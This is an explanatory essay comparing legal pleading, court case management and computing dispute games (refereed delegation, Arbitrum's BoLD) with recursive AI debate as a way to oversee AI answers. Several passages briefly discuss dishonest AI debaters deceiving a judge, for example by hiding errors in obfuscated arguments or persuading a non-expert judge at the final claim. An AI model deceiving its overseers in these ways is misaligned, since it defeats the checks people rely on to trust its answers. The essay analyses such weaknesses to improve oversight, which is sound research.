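Suppose a lender sues on a bond, which is a sealed promise to pay. The borrower admits signing the bond but says the lender later cancelled the debt in writing. The lender admits signing the cancellation but says the borrower obtained it by threats. The borrower denies this. The pleading stops there, and a jury decides only whether the borrower made threats. If so, the lender wins, because the borrower has already admitted everything else.

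*Theory of Pleading* (Blume, 1949) explains that the court treated every fact as true except the one that the last reply denied. The court assumed that a party who could have denied an earlier fact would have done so instead of adding a new one. Judges in recursive debate draw a similar inference from what the debaters leave undisputed. A party in court also could not change position later, so the borrower could not then claim that the signature on the bond was forged.

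Judges decided questions of law and juries usually decided questions of fact, so choosing between a demurrer and a traverse also meant choosing who would decide. A party could not use both against the same matter. If the borrower demurred to the claim and lost, they had no right to a jury trial on whether the signature was genuine. An opponent in a recursive debate takes the same risk by disputing an inference step.

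Stephen thought the system grew out of spoken argument. Before lawyers wrote their pleadings down, judges had to keep the dispute in their heads, and one agreed question was much easier to remember. The sheriff also needed to know the exact question, because early jurors were local people who already knew something about the facts.

### When the last question settled nothing

Parties could also narrow their dispute to a question that did not decide the case. In one of Stephen's examples, a borrower who has promised to pay ten pounds and ten shillings says in defence that they paid ten pounds. The lender should demur, because paying part of a debt is no defence. If the lender instead denies the payment, the jury has to decide whether the borrower paid ten pounds, and a finding that they did would leave open whether they paid the rest. The court could then order a repleader, requiring the parties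 to plead again and find a better question.

The sample debate from Guan and Hou's training experiment had the same fault, because its leaf had no direct connection to the claims above it. AI debate protocols have no equivalent of a repleader, so a ruling on an irrelevant leaf still produces a winner.

As another safeguard, common-law judges checked all the pleadings for a serious legal defect before giving judgment. If the parties were arguing about the legal merits of the third statement but the original claim had no basis in law, the defendant won regardless of those merits. A plaintiff could win even after the jury had found for the defendant, if the defence was true but legally worthless.

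The judges could therefore catch a bad inference several steps above the last dispute. They were experts in the law, and the pleadings were usually short enough to review. A judge in an AI debate may know nothing about the subject, and only the last round counts under the rules of Barnes and colleagues.

### One defence was not enough

In another of Stephen's examples, a borrower has two possible defences. The lender may have forced the borrower to sign the bond, and may also have cancelled the debt later. Either defence would defeat the claim, but the borrower had to choose one. If each had an independent 60% chance of success, the borrower would win 60% of the time with one defence and 84% of the time with both.

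Blume concludes that the single-issue system collapsed because this restriction was unfair. The courts began to allow broad denials that covered several defences, and from 1705 Parliament let defendants plead as many defences as they had, with the court's permission. As a result, according to Hinton (1922) in *Selection of Cases on the Law of Pleading Under Modern Codes*, the pleadings in most kinds of lawsuit came to give the parties little information. English judges tried to make pleading more specific again in 1834, but their new rules mostly made matters worse.

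The rules had also become so technical that people could lose good cases through mistakes in wording. In his 1847 essay *What Shall Be Done with the Practice of the Courts?*, the New York lawyer David Dudley Field complained that "Justice is entangled in the net of forms." He wanted each side to state its case briefly in ordinary language and swear that it believed what it had written. In 1848, New York adopted a code he had prepared, and many other states followed.

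England replaced its system with the Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875, which merged the common-law courts with the Court of Chancery. Chancery judges had not relied on juries or reduced every case to one question. Lobban's *What did the makers of the Judicature Acts understand by 'fusion'?* describes an 1858 objection in the *Solicitors' Journal* to giving common-law courts more of Chancery's work. The objection was that common-law pleading could handle simple facts but could not determine whether someone's dealings were consistent with good faith. Good faith may depend on many small facts taken together, and so may the quality of an AI system's research project.

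Simpler rules did not produce clearer disputes. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Procedure* (1975) reports that almost none of the pleadings in a random survey of the state's Supreme Court produced a single issue. In workplace accident cases, the only allegation defendants commonly left undisputed was that the company being sued was legally a company.

The Commission blamed this partly on the burden of proof. The party who alleges a fact normally has to prove it, and loses on that point if the evidence is evenly balanced. The other party therefore has little reason to admit anything. Under the old single-issue rules, a defendant who denied one fact gave up the chance to dispute the others. Once defendants could deny everything, they had much less reason to concede.

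Recursive debate still imposes that older discipline, because a debater who challenges an objection may lose the whole debate over it. If developers relaxed this rule to be fairer to honest debaters, they might see the same indiscriminate denials that the Commission found.

### How courts and arbitrators narrow disputes now

Modern courts also discourage pointless denials. Under Rule 36 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one party can ask the other to admit a fact. For example, a cyclist injured by a delivery van could ask a company to admit that it owned the van. If the company does not respond within 30 days, the fact counts as admitted. If the company refuses to admit it and the cyclist later proves it, the court can make the company pay the cost of proving it, unless the company had a good reason to refuse. Like the recursion payment in AI debate, this charge discourages prolonging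 a dispute.

Rule 16 lets the judge meet the lawyers before trial to simplify the issues. In the cyclist's case, they might agree that the only questions left are whether the driver was careless and how much money the cyclist lost. The judge's final pretrial order then controls the trial, and a party who wants to change it must show that keeping it would cause serious injustice.

In England, the court can direct the two sides' experts to discuss the case and write a joint statement. Two engineers might agree on how far a wall has moved but disagree about whether tree roots or a leaking drain moved it. They would list both points in the statement and summarise their reasons for disagreeing. This resembles the protocol of Jiang and colleagues, in which two models look together for the crux of their disagreement. But the experts' agreement binds the parties only if they accept it, so it is weaker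 than a debater's concession.

Building disputes can involve dozens of separate complaints, so courts use a table called a Scott schedule. Each row covers one item, such as a leaking roof, and might give the owner's complaint, the cost of repair and the builder's answer. The judge can then rule on each row separately, so an owner who loses on a cracked tile can still win on the roof.

Arbitrators, whom the parties appoint to decide a dispute outside court, use similar documents. In arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the parties and arbitrators sign terms of reference at the start. These summarise the claims and usually list the issues, and a party then needs permission to add a new claim. A Redfern schedule is a table that narrows the dispute over which documents to exchange, but not the main dispute. One side lists the documents it wants and why, the other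 adds its objections, and the arbitrators write their decision beside each request.

These tools can make a disagreement clearer, but that doesn't show that they save time. The New South Wales Commission observed that even after the parties had exchanged documents, written questions and requests for admissions, they often needed a Scott schedule or a pretrial conference to find out what the other side's case was. That is a good argument for the schedule, but it also suggests that the earlier steps achieved too little for the work they required. Reforms can also create new disputes. Lobban cites an English legal journal of 1859 that blamed New York's new procedure for much litigation on technical points, often about which cases should go to a jury.

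Even after this narrowing, a modern court usually keeps several issues open and weighs the evidence on all of them. If the cyclist fails to prove that the driver ran a red light, the judge or jury can still find that the driver was going too fast. In a recursive debate, an opponent who chose to dispute the colour of the light and failed to prove the point would lose the whole debate.

Courts have a stronger reason than AI developers to avoid that result. A litigant usually has one chance to win a case, so losing it because of a poor choice of issue is a serious injustice. Debate training involves many debates, and an honest debater can lose some of them without harm if honest debaters still win more often. But once developers use a debate to decide whether to trust a particular answer, they face the same problem as a court.

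### Two servers and a referee

Computer scientists have a form of narrowing much closer to recursive debate. Suppose someone with a slow computer pays two companies to run the same long program on their servers, and the servers return different results. The customer knows at least one company is honest, but not which. A referee could rerun the whole program, but then the customer would have had little need for the servers.

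*Verde* (2025), a paper on checking outsourced machine-learning work, summarises **refereed delegation**, a method that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published in 2013. The referee uses repeated halving, as in the AI debate version, but at each midpoint the servers send a fingerprint of their memory instead of the full memory. A fingerprint is a short string of bits calculated from the memory. Changing even one bit of memory changes the fingerprint, and finding two different memories with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

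The referee compares the two servers' fingerprints at each midpoint to choose which half to examine next. This continues until only one step is left, with the servers reporting the same memory before it but different memory after it. The referee runs that step to see which server was wrong.

With 256-bit fingerprints, each server sends only 5,120 bits over 20 halvings, however large its memory is. At the end, a server must also supply the few pieces of memory that the disputed step uses, with a short proof that they match the fingerprint.

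The honest server has run every step itself, so the referee can compare the two servers' records to find a point where they diverge. Neither server has to search the other's work for a mistake, and the dishonest server cannot hide an error by spreading it across many steps, as a debater can with an obfuscated argument. But this works only if the honest server can run the whole program. In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, neither debater can check every possible factor, so the honest side has no complete record to compare.

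### A dispute game on Ethereum

Blockchains use this kind of game to protect large sums of money. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain. Running a program on a blockchain is expensive because all the computers repeat the same calculations. An optimistic rollup is a service that does most of the calculations elsewhere and posts only the results to the blockchain. The results stand unless somebody challenges them in time.

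Arbitrum is an optimistic rollup on the Ethereum blockchain. When two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single instruction, which Ethereum can check at little cost. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), Arbitrum's current dispute protocol, BoLD, has been running on Ethereum since February 12, 2025. Challengers have a week, and an honest party needs at most about 60 transactions to complete a dispute. The paper estimates that an attacker who got a false result accepted could steal about $10 billion.

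*Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) explains that one honest checker is enough to keep a rollup's operator honest, because anyone can rerun the calculations and issue a challenge. But checking costs money, so people may assume somebody else has done it, especially if cheating seems unlikely. Debate training could have a similar problem, because once the proponent rarely lies, the opponent gains little by looking for lies and may get worse at finding them.

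Attackers can also try to exhaust an honest party. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) warns that many dishonest participants can make more false claims than one honest challenger can afford to dispute. Its protocol protects an honest party who faces many challengers by dividing the disputes into growing batches. The winnings from one batch pay the deposits for the next. If the party starts with one dispute and each batch is twice as large as the last, ten batches are enough for 1,023 disputes.

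An attacker can also bribe the people who add transactions to the blockchain so that they leave out the honest party's moves until time runs out. This is one reason for allowing a whole week. All these attacks are meant to stop an honest party from reaching the last step, because an attacker has little hope of winning once Ethereum checks the disputed instruction. In AI debate, by contrast, a liar may reach the last claim and still persuade the judge.

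### Checking machine-learning computations

*Verde* applies refereed delegation to machine learning, so that customers can check whether a company has trained or run a model as agreed. But two honest servers can get slightly different results from the same program, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. In a common number format, adding 10<sup>20</sup>, −10<sup>20</sup> and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding −10<sup>20</sup> and 1 first gives −10<sup>20</sup>, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and adding 10<sup>20</sup> then gives 0.

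Different chips may do the additions in different orders, so the referee could find a disagreement between two honest servers and declare one of them wrong. *Verde* uses software that makes every chip do the arithmetic in the same order, so honest servers get results that match to the last bit. Arbitrum likewise depends on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that always gives the same result from the same starting point.

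Nobody can standardise human judgement in this way. If two honest historians dated a letter and wrote down every step of their reasoning, they would probably disagree early on, perhaps about how worn the paper looked. Repeated halving could lead the referee to that step even if the disagreement had no effect on the date. The referee would also have no exact procedure for deciding which historian was right about the paper.

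Refereed delegation can therefore answer only some questions about AI. It can show that a company ran the agreed training program, but not that the resulting model gives true answers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a problem closer to AI debate. Two competing provers, which may be AI systems, help someone assess a model without looking inside it, and at least one of the provers is honest. According to the paper, existing refereed delegation protocols do not seem to apply directly to this problem.
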